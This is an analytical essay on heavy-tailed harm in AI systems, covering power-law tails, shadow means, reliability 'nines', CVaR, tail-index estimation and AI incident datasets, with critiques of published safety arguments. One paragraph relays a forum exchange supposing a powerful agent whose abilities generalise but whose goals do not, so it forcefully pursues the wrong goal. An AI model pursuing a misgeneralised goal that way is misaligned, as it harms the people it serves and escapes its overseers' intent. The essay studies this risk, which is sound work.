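When α is well above 1, the cap hardly matters. When α is below 1, the cap makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the cap is. The harm also remains concentrated in a few events. With α = 0.5 and a cap of one million, the worst 1% of events cause 91% of the harm.

Past events may not reveal the cap. With α = 0.5 and a cap of a billion, only about one event in a thousand exceeds a million. About nine times out of ten, a record of 100 events would therefore contain none that large, and would look much like one from a distribution capped at a million.

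Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to estimate the mean when the cap is known but far beyond anything in the record. They replace each observed harm y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

For harms far below H, z is almost the same as y, but as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. They fit a power-law tail to the z values, which have no cap, and then convert the result back to the original scale. They call the answer the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

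For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb set H at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020. Among epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with an observed mean of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics were included, the method raised the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the same method gave a standard deviation for war deaths about three times the observed one.

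These estimates depend on how the probabilities decline near the cap, where there are no observations. Taleb and Cirillo show that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than their smooth method when α is below 1. Corral objects that we can't simply assume the shape of this decline. The shadow mean is therefore better evidence that the observed average may be too low than it is evidence of what the correct average is.

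A cap on each loss may do little to limit the total. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Its contracts usually have a maximum claim, but it may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and each new one increases how much it could lose at once. A developer that limits how much money each copy of a model can spend would have the same problem if thousands of copies shared a flaw.

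## Why rare inputs and extreme harms are separate matters

A system can encounter thousands of rare situations without failing disastrously, while one that handles the same few situations every day can still cause a disaster. The argument's premise about inputs (premise 1) therefore does not imply its premise about harm (premise 2). The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Harm per failure varies little | Harm per failure is heavy-tailed |
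|---|---|---|
| **A few kinds make up nearly all inputs** | A program that reads typed postcodes | A program that sells futures on an exchange |
| **Very many kinds, each rare** | A program that tags holiday photos | An AI agent that runs many companies' computers |

A photo tagger will receive rare inputs, such as pictures of axolotls, sousaphones and half-eaten cakes, and may get most of them wrong. But a wrong tag usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time, so a thousand wrong tags do about a thousand times the harm of one.

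The selling program is modelled on the one in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official report, which TraderPlanet quotes, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program was set to make up 9% of trading volume, so it sold faster as trading picked up. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that an earlier sale, which involved manual trading, took five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the fund sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes. Some shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

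The exchange, CME, defended the order in a statement that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reposted. The order made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and CME called it consistent with market practices. The order was ordinary, but the market was already unusually volatile that afternoon and had few buyers. The trouble did not require a long tail of inputs, since the program set its pace by a single number and volatile days are familiar.

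The agent in the last cell would receive requests that nobody had made before, and its mistakes could spread from machine to machine. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a partly similar real case, the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled at once and blocked traffic across the city. One unusual input affected much of the fleet, although the fleet's size limited the damage.

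### Expected harm, one kind of input at a time

To see when the two tails are linked, we can split the expected harm by kind of input:

expected harm per use = sum over all k of f_k × q_k × s_k

Here f_k is the frequency of kind k, q_k is the probability that the system fails on it, and s_k is the average severity of those failures.

Engineers already assess self-driving cars in this way. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, multiply the exposure to a scenario by the probability of a crash and by the consequences of that crash, then add up the results for every scenario the car is meant to handle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) splits the crash probability into the probability that the car behaves hazardously and the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision.

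*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that how often a car encounters a given situation depends partly on the driving system itself, whereas an earlier study had estimated this exposure from human drivers on a set route. An automated car that brakes more sharply than people do, for example, will more often have another car too close behind it.

In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of situation that follow the 1/k pattern, the 100 most common kinds make up 53% of inputs and the other 9,900 make up 47%.

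| How the 9,900 rarer kinds differ from the common ones | Their share of expected harm |
|---|---|
| No difference | 47% |
| Fail 10 times as often | 90% |
| Do 10 times the harm per failure | 90% |
| Fail 10 times as often and do 10 times the harm | 99% |
| Fail 10 times as often but do a tenth of the harm | 47% |

Rare kinds of input cause more than their share of the harm only if the average harm per input is higher for them than for common kinds. That average is the system's failure rate on those inputs multiplied by the average harm per failure.

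Only severity can make the harm heavy-tailed, though. If rare kinds merely fail more often, the result is a great many failures of the usual size. Suppose instead that the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k², that every kind fails equally often, and that a failure on kind k does k units of harm. The probability that a failure comes from a kind beyond the k-th is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the probability that its harm exceeds x is roughly proportional to 1/x. That is a power law with α = 1. More generally, if frequency falls like k^(−a), with a above 1, and severity rises like k^b, then

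α = (a − 1)/b

In the example, a kind that is a hundredth as common does ten times the harm. If it did only about three times the harm, α would be 2.

Harm can also be heavy-tailed without such a link, because s_k is only an average. Failures on one very common kind of input might cost $100 nearly every time but $10 million once.

### Whether rare kinds fail more often

Feldman's account of memorisation gives a good theoretical reason to expect more errors on rare inputs, since a model can only guess on kinds of input it has never seen. But inputs that are rare in the training data may be common in the world. Koopman gives the example of high-visibility vests, which a car may recognise poorly if its developers kept it away from construction zones during training. Such a gap can do more harm than a truly rare input because the input comes up more often in actual use, which is the frequency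 f_k measures.

Koopman counts any mistake by a self-driving car as an edge case unless an equipment fault caused it, because the mistake shows that training did not cover the situation well enough, however common the situation is. This may be a useful rule for engineers, since it stops companies from excusing a failure as a freak event. But it makes the link between edge cases and failure true by definition, so that link can't be used as evidence that rare situations cause most failures.

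The evidence is mixed on whether failures come from inputs that are rare in the ordinary sense. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the industry doesn't count many of the recent robotaxi mishaps as edge cases because the situations, such as meeting a school bus, are relatively common.

### Whether rare kinds do more harm

Crash statistics allow a rough check. Wang (2019), in *Target Crash Population For Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, sorted American crashes from 2011 to 2015 by what was happening just before impact. The last column below shows deaths divided by crashes.

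| Kind of crash | Share of all crashes | Share of all deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 29.4% | 3.8% | 0.7 |
| Leaving the lane | 19.4% | 44.3% | 13.2 |
| Changing lanes | 8.7% | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| Backing | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 1.9% | 12.3% | 36.8 |

The severity of a crash seems to depend on speed and on who is hit, not on how rare that kind of crash is. The rarest kind in the table is the deadliest, but backing crashes are nearly as rare and are the least deadly. Leaving the lane is common and accounts for more deaths than the other four kinds combined.

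The table is weak evidence about AI systems because the drivers were human and the number of crashes of each kind reflects both how often a situation arises and how often drivers fail in it. It does show that severity has to be measured for each kind of crash and cannot be inferred from frequency. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Cost Estimates by Maximum Police-Reported Injury Severity Within Selected Crash Geometries* (2005) does this for a practical reason. Some road safety measures reduce one type of crash and increase another, so the total number of crashes can mislead about whether a measure helped.

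### One phrase for several tails

Hendrycks and colleagues conflated rare inputs with extreme harms in their 2021 agenda, using "long tail" for both. They cited the Flash Crash as proof that computers can both create and succumb to "long tail events". In the next paragraph, they applied the term to odd stop signs, which they called rare but "extremely impactful", citing Taleb's book on fat tails. Two paragraphs later, they used it for the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

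Taleb's book does not support the claim about stop signs, because it deals with quantities where one observation can outweigh all the others, such as wealth or deaths in epidemics. A car can kill someone by misreading an odd stop sign or by missing a plain one, but either way only a limited number of people are in its path. Some odd signs are probably safer to get wrong, since a car that obeys a stop sign on a pedestrian's shirt makes an unnecessary stop, while a car that misses a real one drives into a junction without stopping.

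The other examples do involve extreme harm, although the agenda overstates one of them. The Flash Crash "wiped away" a trillion dollars, but the market regained much of it the same day, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reports. The financial crisis and the pandemic were not cases of a machine learning system receiving an unusual input.

A more charitable reading is that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted systems to withstand both unusual inputs and extreme events, and used one phrase for convenience. Parts of the text support this. Their research directions list "Black Swans, long tails, and structurally novel events" as separate items. A footnote defines risk as the product of a hazard's prevalence, the exposure to it and its harmful effect. In the footnote's example of a wet floor, a fan dries the floor sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a young adult who slips is hurt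 less than an elderly person. So they could distinguish how often something happens from how much harm it does.

The advice is reasonable on this reading, but the stop signs no longer count as evidence for premise 2. The only remaining evidence for it is the Flash Crash and the comparison with disasters outside machine learning.

Koopman makes a similar jump when explaining why edge cases matter. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a million-dollar prize, although the big prizes matter most. Koopman compares severe crashes to these jackpots. Lottery tickets are all one kind of input and differ only in their payouts, but the article then describes a heavy tail as a huge number of different events, each unlikely.

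Two other tails are easy to mistake for these. The first is in how the probability of an unwanted answer varies from one query to another, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies. This concerns q_k, not severity. The second is in news coverage. In the incident collections used in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), most incidents had few news reports, and even large ones rarely had more than 40 or 50, but report counts measure attention rather than harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to help tell a real change in risk from a burst of interest.

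### The insurer that prevents 95% of its fires

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* also covers both rare inputs and extreme harms, and the comments under it help separate the two. In its example, a fire insurance company takes in $2.5 million a month, and claims of about N million dollars arrive once every N^1.5 months. According to the post, the company's expected loss is infinite and remains so even after it prevents 95% of the fires.

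The numbers in the story don't support this. The formula gives $5 million about once every 11 months and $25 million about once every 125 months, which matches the post's "once a year" and "once a decade". So the probability that a month's claims reach $N million is roughly N^(−1.5), a power law with α = 1.5, which has a finite mean. The post seems to have used 1.5 as the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. That would make α only 0.5, and claims of $5 million or more would then arrive almost every other month.

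The table shows the results for both versions, assuming that each month's claims come from one fire of at least $1 million and that the company prevents the smallest 95% of fires. The last row adds the $10 billion limit that one reader suggested.

| Version of the story | Average monthly claims before prevention | After prevention |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, no limit | $3 million | $1.1 million |
| α = 0.5, no limit | infinite | infinite |
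| α = 0.5, limit of $10 billion | $100 million | $84 million |

With α = 1.5, fixing the ordinary fires turns a company that loses half a million dollars a month into a profitable one. With α = 0.5, the company is ruined whether or not its liability is limited. The replies that objected to infinite losses were right that an insurer's liability is limited, but the company's survival depends more on α.

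Another reader questioned the claim that preventing small fires removes the warning of large ones. The story only works if large and small fires have unrelated causes, and in that case small fires could never have given much warning of large ones. They might still have shown that fires vary greatly in size, but not which cause of large fires to look for.

In reply to the objection about limits, the post's author conceded that most events are bounded in size. The author wrote that long-tail problems mostly come from many unrelated rare events, each with significant but limited consequences, and that existential risk is an exception. The author thus gives up, for most cases, the claim that harm is heavy-tailed, and relies instead on the long tail of inputs.

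The second half of the post was already about inputs. Its example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem. The post counts 100^6, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. (The number of different groups of six is about 1.2 billion, still far too many to test.) A reader replied that this makes such failures numerous but not necessarily likely. In terms of the formula, the post counts the kinds without estimating f_k or q_k for any of them. The reader also thought that real failures at the time looked simpler, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

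Fixing surprises as they appear can fail even when no surprise is worse than another. In Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing every one that came up achieved almost nothing. How much this matters depends on the product. One commenter noted that the big technology companies build very complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The author agreed, but said they could not work this way if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody.

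They also discussed the exception, existential risk. The commenter expected AI systems to make dumb mistakes in rare situations, some of them perhaps fatal, but thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake. A system would have to pursue one competently in circumstances unlike any it had encountered, and a system able to do that would also handle rare situations well. If so, the worst harm would come from the systems that cope best with unusual inputs, which is the opposite of the link the argument relies on.

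The commenter also raised an objection to this reasoning, that a system's abilities may generalise well while its goals generalise badly. The post's author roughly agreed, and added that turning human wishes into a goal has its own long tail of corner cases. Hendrycks's scenario, in which a novel event leads a powerful agent to pursue the wrong goal forcefully, depends on the same distinction, because the event has to disrupt the agent's goal while leaving its abilities intact.

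## Why average error rates mislead when harm is heavy-tailed

Average-case testing can mislead in two ways. An error rate counts every failure equally, so it leaves out how much harm each one does. Testers can correct for that by averaging the harm from the failures they see, but if harm is heavy-tailed, that average will usually be too low.

### Two systems over a million uses

Suppose System A fails once in 100 uses, and every failure causes 1 unit of harm. System B fails once in 10,000 uses, but the harm from its failures follows a Pareto distribution with minimum L = 10 and α = 1.1. The mean harm per failure of System B is αL/(α − 1) = 1.1 × 10/0.1 = 110.

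| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million uses | 10,000 | 100 |
| Mean cost per failure | 1 | 110 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 11,000 |

System B's error rate is a hundred times lower, but its expected harm is 10% higher. This would also be true without a heavy tail, if each of System B's failures caused exactly 110 units of harm. The heavy tail makes the higher expected harm harder to notice, because about 93% of the failures cause less than 110 units.

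Taleb sums up the point as "payoff swamps probability", and notes that someone whose forecasts are 99.99% accurate, the same as System B's success rate, can still go bankrupt. He compares an ordinary plane crash, which kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, with an imaginary one that kills everybody who has ever flown. It makes sense to count ordinary crashes and try to reduce their number, but with the imaginary kind the priority is to limit the damage.

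Taleb also claims that investment funds with impeccable records were the ones that failed in 2008 and 2009. His only support is a personal communication about funds that collapsed, which is weak evidence that a clean record is a bad sign.

### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

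System A has a success rate of 99%, or two nines, and System B has a success rate of 99.99%, or four nines. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures.

Counting nines is useful when success rates are so high that they look alike. In a million uses, a system with three nines fails 1,000 times and one with five nines fails 10 times. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for such differences between language models. They made about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by varying the names and numbers in a template. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, two models both scored above 99.9% on one template, but one failed on 0.025% of the problems and the other on 0.061%. A test of a thousand problems would probably have shown no failures for the first model and at most one for the second.

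High reliability takes many tests to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random tests.

They marked each answer right or wrong, which is reasonable for school maths. But they also said extra nines matter for refusing harmful requests, where one lapse might produce an insult and another might produce instructions for a weapon. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats failure as all or nothing, as software engineers do when they check whether a program meets its specification. It defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. For 100 tasks, that probability is 37% for System A and 99% for System B, although System B is expected to do more harm.

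Hendrycks and Mazeika apply nines of reliability to existential catastrophe, where severity hardly varies. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, adding a nine divides that rate by ten, so civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. This reasoning holds only if the nines measure how reliably catastrophes are avoided. A developer who fixes nine-tenths of a chatbot's spelling mistakes might add a nine to its overall reliability without making a catastrophe any less likely.

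Safety engineers avoid this problem by setting targets for failures of a stated severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites aviation's target for catastrophic failures and the limit on dangerous failures set by SIL 4, the strictest level of an international safety standard. For AI agents, it proposes assessing whether the harm from failures stays within bounds separately from the agent's consistency, its handling of unusual conditions and its ability to recognise when it is likely to fail.

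Testers can also estimate the probability that severity reaches a chosen level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for responses that run on far too long and waste computing power, measuring severity by the number of generated tokens (pieces of text).

Counting losses above a threshold still doesn't measure how large they are. Taleb warns against estimating the expected harm from losses above K by multiplying K by the probability of exceeding it. In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, losses above K average 1.5K if α = 3 but 11K if α = 1.1.

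### Why the average cost usually comes out too low

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which is the formula for expected harm used earlier. It also states that heavy-tailed severity is common in AI agents, because most of their failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Many distributions fit that description, including some with a maximum loss, so it does not establish a power law.

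The formula needs the true expected severity, and testers have only the average of the failures they have recorded. To see why this average tends to be low, start with a single failure. In a Pareto distribution with minimum L, the probability that its cost exceeds the mean m is (L/m)^α. Since m = αL/(α − 1), the ratio L/m is (α − 1)/α, so

P(cost is below the mean) = 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α

With more failures, the average gets closer to the mean, but possibly very slowly. If α is between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α − 1)/α), where n is the number of failures, and the probability that the average is too low approaches 1/α, which is more than one half. If the variance is finite, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and the average eventually falls below the mean about half the time.

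| Distribution of costs | One failure costs less than the mean | Average of very many failures is below the mean | Failures needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 93% | 91% | about 2,000 times as many |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 81% | 67% | 8 times as many |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 70% | 50% | 4 times as many |
| Exponential (thin tail) | 63% | 50% | 4 times as many |

Rare, very large losses contribute much of the mean when harm is heavy-tailed. Most records of a system's losses contain too few of these large losses, so their averages are below the true mean. A few records contain an enormous loss, and their averages are far above the true mean. These errors cancel out over many records, so the sample average is unbiased, but a developer usually has only one record.

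Over a million uses, the median total harm from System B's failures is about 4,900, less than half the expected 11,000. System A's total is almost always close to 10,000. So in about nine trials out of ten, System B would look less harmful than System A, even if the testers recorded all the harm correctly. It would take more than ten billion failures for the median of System B's average harm to come within 10% of the true mean.

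According to Taleb, a tester needs 737 observations from a one-sided distribution with a power-law tail to estimate the mean as accurately as 30 observations from a bell curve would, if the tail exponent α is 1.5. If α is 1.25, the tester needs about 1.9 million. Taleb concludes that the mean of a one-sided distribution with a very heavy tail can't be estimated properly from the sample average, and he prefers to calculate the mean from an estimate of α.

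Taleb objects to discarding the largest loss as an outlier to steady the average, because that loss is the most informative observation. It is still worth checking that the loss is real and not a clerical error. System B's average is usually too low already, and discarding large losses would lower it further.

### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst x% of cases. CVaR95, for example, covers the worst 5%. Unlike a threshold, it depends on how bad those cases are.

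CVaR95, the mean harm across the worst 5% of cases, depends heavily on which cases the testers include. Among failures alone, it is 1 for System A and about 1,700 for System B. Among all uses, it is 0.20 for System A and 0.22 for System B. Fewer than 5% of uses fail in either system, so the worst 5% includes every failure and some harmless uses. CVaR95 then equals the mean harm per use divided by 0.05, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

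*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this result. If outcomes short of the best possible one are rarer than the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, CVaR moves exactly with the mean.

Their experiments with language models showed the same effect. They compared two ways of choosing which steps of a task to test more often, one aimed at estimating CVaR and the other the mean. Aiming at the mean worked as well or better on questions about company accounts, where failures were rare. But on exam questions, where failures were more common, aiming at CVaR gave clearly smaller errors in 23 of 24 comparisons under a scoring rule that heavily penalised confident mistakes.

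A developer whose system rarely fails therefore has to choose a much smaller share or calculate CVaR among failures only. Either way, the result depends heavily on the tail index α. As calculated earlier, the average of the worst fraction q of failures in a Pareto distribution is q^(−1/α) times the mean. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and so is CVaR. The table shows the worst 5% of failures for a minimum cost of 10.

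| Tail index | Cost at which the worst 5% begins | Average cost within the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 27 | 41 |
| α = 1.5 | 74 | 221 |
| α = 1.1 | 152 | about 1,700 |
| α = 1.01 | 194 | about 20,000 |
| α = 1 | 200 | infinite |

As α falls from 1.1 to 1, the loss at which the worst 5% begins rises by less than a third, but the average loss beyond that point (CVaR95) goes from about 1,700 to infinity. This won't be obvious from a record of failures, because the average of recorded losses is always finite. With 100 failures, the estimate of CVaR95 is the average of the five largest losses. If α = 1.1, that estimate will typically be about a quarter of the true value.

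### SHARP and the worst 5% of prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR95 to compare eleven language models. They gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three other models then judged every response without seeing which model had written it, and rated it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. (Two of the judges were also among the eleven models tested.) The researchers converted the ratings into a score h between 0 and 1 for each of the four kinds of harm, and combined them as

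risk score = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A score of 0.5 on one kind of harm adds 0.7 to the total, and a score of 0.9 adds 2.3. CVaR95 is the average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of them.

Abhishek and colleagues reported that models with similar average risk could differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results for the models do not show this. The table gives results for six of the eleven models, and its last column is calculated from the other two columns.

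| Model | Average risk score | CVaR95 | Share of total risk from the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Ranking the eleven models by CVaR95 instead of the average swaps only two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their averages are nearly the same, and their CVaR95 values differ by only 8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that CVaR95 would reverse, but those models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The average also separates the best model from the worst more sharply, since it spans a 14-fold range across the models and CVaR95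 spans only a fivefold one.

*SHARP* therefore gives little support to the claim that averages conceal dangerous models, but it is not strong evidence against the claim either. Its scores are ratings of single responses, and Abhishek and colleagues say these are not calibrated to real-world harm. A small constant in the full formula also caps the scores, so a response that led to a thousand deaths could not score much higher than a very offensive one.

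The last column shows that risk was concentrated in fewer prompts for the models with lower averages. CVaR95 is about 11 times the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the worst 5% of prompts account for over half of its total score, compared with about 4 times the average for Llama 3.1 405B. If a model improved until it gave harmful responses to fewer than 5% of the prompts and scored zero on the rest, its CVaR95 would be exactly 20 times its average, as in the proof by Bourigault and colleagues. CVaR95 would then no longer distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones.

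### When an average is good enough

Averages work well when the harm per failure has a low maximum, as with the program that tags holiday photos. Suppose no failure of System B could cause a loss of more than 1,000. Its mean loss per failure would drop from 110 to about 47, and testers could estimate that mean from 100 failures with a standard error of about 23%. But the maximum must be low enough for testers to see losses close to it.

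Tail measures can be noisy, which is another argument for using averages. In *SHARP*, CVaR95 could not reliably separate 11 of the 55 pairs of models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% confidence interval is 2.0 to 2.3 for the average and 6.9 to 10.2 for CVaR95, which is almost three times as wide relative to the estimate. For several other models, CVaR95 was no noisier than the average. The noise would be much worse with uncapped power-law losses. But the average loss has the same problem in a distribution like System B's, because it depends on the same few losses.

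The error rate avoids this noise because it ignores severity, which makes it useful for comparing versions of one system. If an update halves the rate of every kind of failure and leaves the severity of failures unchanged, expected harm also halves for any α that gives a finite mean. Even if the mean is infinite, failures above any given severity become half as frequent. Developers can detect this improvement without knowing anything about the tail.

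The comparison fails if the update changes the mix of failures. If engineers fix the least harmful 90% of System B's failures, its error rate falls tenfold, but its expected harm falls by only about 19%. Navaie argues that the 0.1% of cases a system gets wrong are more informative than its 99.9% score. A list of those failures, with the harm from each, would at least show whether an update had removed only the least harmful ones.

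## Estimating how heavy a tail is, and what data on AI harms allow

The comparison of Systems A and B used an assumed tail index α of 1.1 for System B's failures. In practice, testers have to estimate α from the largest recorded losses. They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for describing the largest values in a sample and extrapolating beyond them.

### Two limit theorems

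The central limit theorem explains why the average of many independent losses with a finite variance roughly follows a bell curve, whatever distribution the losses came from. Extreme value theory has two similar theorems about the largest losses.

The first is about maxima. Take the largest of n independent losses from one distribution, subtract a constant and divide by another, where both constants may depend on n. Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943) showed that if the result settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must have the form

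P(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ (xi) determines which of three families the distribution belongs to.

| Family | ξ | Tail of the losses | Largest of n losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | above 0 | A power law with α = 1/ξ | Grows like n^(1/α) |
| Gumbel | 0 | Falls faster than any power law, as in the exponential and log-normal | Grows more slowly than any power of n |
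| Weibull | below 0 | Stops at a finite maximum | Approaches that maximum |

For example, if α is 1.5, the largest loss in a record ten times as long is typically 4.6 times as large. A ξ of zero does not mean that large losses are negligible, because the Gumbel family, for which ξ is zero, includes the heavy-tailed log-normal.

The second theorem, which Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved, uses every loss above a threshold u instead of only the largest. For the same distributions, if u is high enough, the amount by which a loss exceeds u roughly follows

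P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the same number as before. If losses follow a power law with α = 1.5, losses above $1 million exceed that threshold by $2 million on average, and losses above $10 million exceed that threshold by $20 million on average. In an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same at every threshold.

Neither theorem specifies how large n or u must be.

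### The Hill estimator

The most common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. It has four steps.

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
2. Take the k largest, and use the next one down as the threshold u.
3. Divide each of the k losses by u and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the logarithms. This average estimates 1/α, so its reciprocal estimates α.

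Suppose the six largest losses, in thousands of dollars, are 100, 60, 30, 20, 15 and 10. With k = 5, the threshold is 10. Dividing the other five losses by 10 and taking natural logarithms gives 2.30, 1.79, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.41. Their average is 1.26, and the estimate of α is the reciprocal, about 0.8.

The method works because the logarithm turns a power law into an exponential distribution. If P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, then

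P(ln(X/u) > t) = e^(−αt)

and the mean of that exponential distribution is 1/α.

With k extreme losses, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√k. For an estimate of 1.2 from 50 extreme losses, this is 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. The mean loss is infinite if α is 1 or less, so 50 extreme losses are too few to tell whether it is finite. For the interval to exclude 1, an estimate of 1.2 would have to come from at least 139 extreme losses, and an estimate of 1.1 from at least 465. If only the worst 5% of failures count as extreme, we would have to record the losses from about 2,800 failures in the first case and 9,300 in the second.

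Published figures are easy to misread because authors use different numbers to describe the same tail. A tail with α = 1.5 may be reported as 1.5, as 0.67 (ξ = 1/α) or as 2.5 (the density exponent, α + 1).

### From the tail index to the average loss

An estimate of α also gives an estimate of the mean. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 failures. The worst 50 cost more than $100,000 each, and the other 950 cost $8,000 on average. If the losses above $100,000 follow a power law, then

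mean = 0.95 × $8,000 + 0.05 × $100,000 × α/(α − 1)

| Tail index | Mean cost of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1.53 | $22,000 |
| 1.2 | $37,600 |
| 1.05 | $112,600 |
| 0.87 | infinite |

All four values of α are within the 95% interval for an estimate of 1.2, so the company still does not know its mean cost.

This method is less sensitive to a single loss than the sample average. If the largest loss had been $30 million instead of $3 million, the sample average would have been $27,000 higher. The estimate of α would have been 1.14 instead of 1.2, and the mean calculated from it would have been about $11,500 higher.

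The calculation also includes losses larger than any on record, which Taleb calls the hidden tail. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a record of 100 failures, the hidden tail typically accounts for about 64% of the expected harm.

### How the estimate can go wrong

A low threshold leaves more losses to estimate from, which reduces the standard error, but the losses just above it may not follow a power law. Analysts often choose the threshold by plotting the estimate against k and looking for a flat stretch, which does not always exist. The table shows what the Hill estimator would give for a very large sample from a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.5.

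| Losses used | Estimate of α |
|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 1.4 |
| Worst 1% | 2.0 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2.4 |

The estimate keeps rising because a log-normal has no tail index. A developer who used the worst 50 of 500 such failures would get an estimate of about 1.4, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.8. This would suggest an infinite variance, although the variance is finite. The disagreement over epidemics, where a log-normal fitted the deaths as well as a power law did, is a real case of this problem.

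Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, proposed a more systematic test. They try every threshold and keep the one above which a power law fits best. Then they simulate many datasets from the fitted power law and repeat the fitting on each. They reject the power law if fewer than 10% of the simulated datasets fit at least as badly as the real one. They also check whether another distribution, such as the log-normal, fits better.

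They tried this on 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, and rejected the power law for seven. One of the seven was the size of American wildfires, where a power law with a cut-off fitted better. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few data, because a small sample rarely gives grounds to reject a proposed distribution.

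The standard error assumes that the losses are independent. If 50 losses come from ten flaws, and each flaw caused five nearly equal losses, they give only about as much information as ten independent losses. The interval around an estimate of 1.2 then runs from about 0.5 to 1.9. AI losses may be dependent in this way because many companies use the same few models, so one flaw can cause losses at many of them.

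Past data can also mislead when conditions change. Suppose 99% of a company's failures come from chatbots, whose losses have α = 3, and 1% come from newly introduced agents, whose losses have α = 1.2 and the same minimum. Agents cause most of the losses greater than 13 times the minimum, but fewer than one failure in a thousand is that large. A record of a few hundred failures would therefore look like α = 3, even though agents determine the far tail.

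### Records of AI incidents

To estimate the tail exponent α for harm from AI, researchers need a list of failures with the size of the harm in each. Existing records mostly count something else or sort harms into grades of severity.

Zhang and colleagues report a power-law exponent of 2.53 for the AI incidents in RiskNet. They grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, and the exponent describes the number of reports per incident, not the harm. They do not specify whether it is the exponent of the survival function, which would make α 2.53 and the variance finite, or of the density, which would make α 1.53 and the variance infinite.

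The exponent may not describe news coverage well either, because it depends on how the software grouped the reports. The software added a report to an incident only if it matched every report already there. Zhang and colleagues first tried a looser rule, which put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. Under the final rule, the largest incident has 151 reports. The software looked for matches to each report only among the 150 most similar reports on each of two measures, so this search limit may have cut off the tail.

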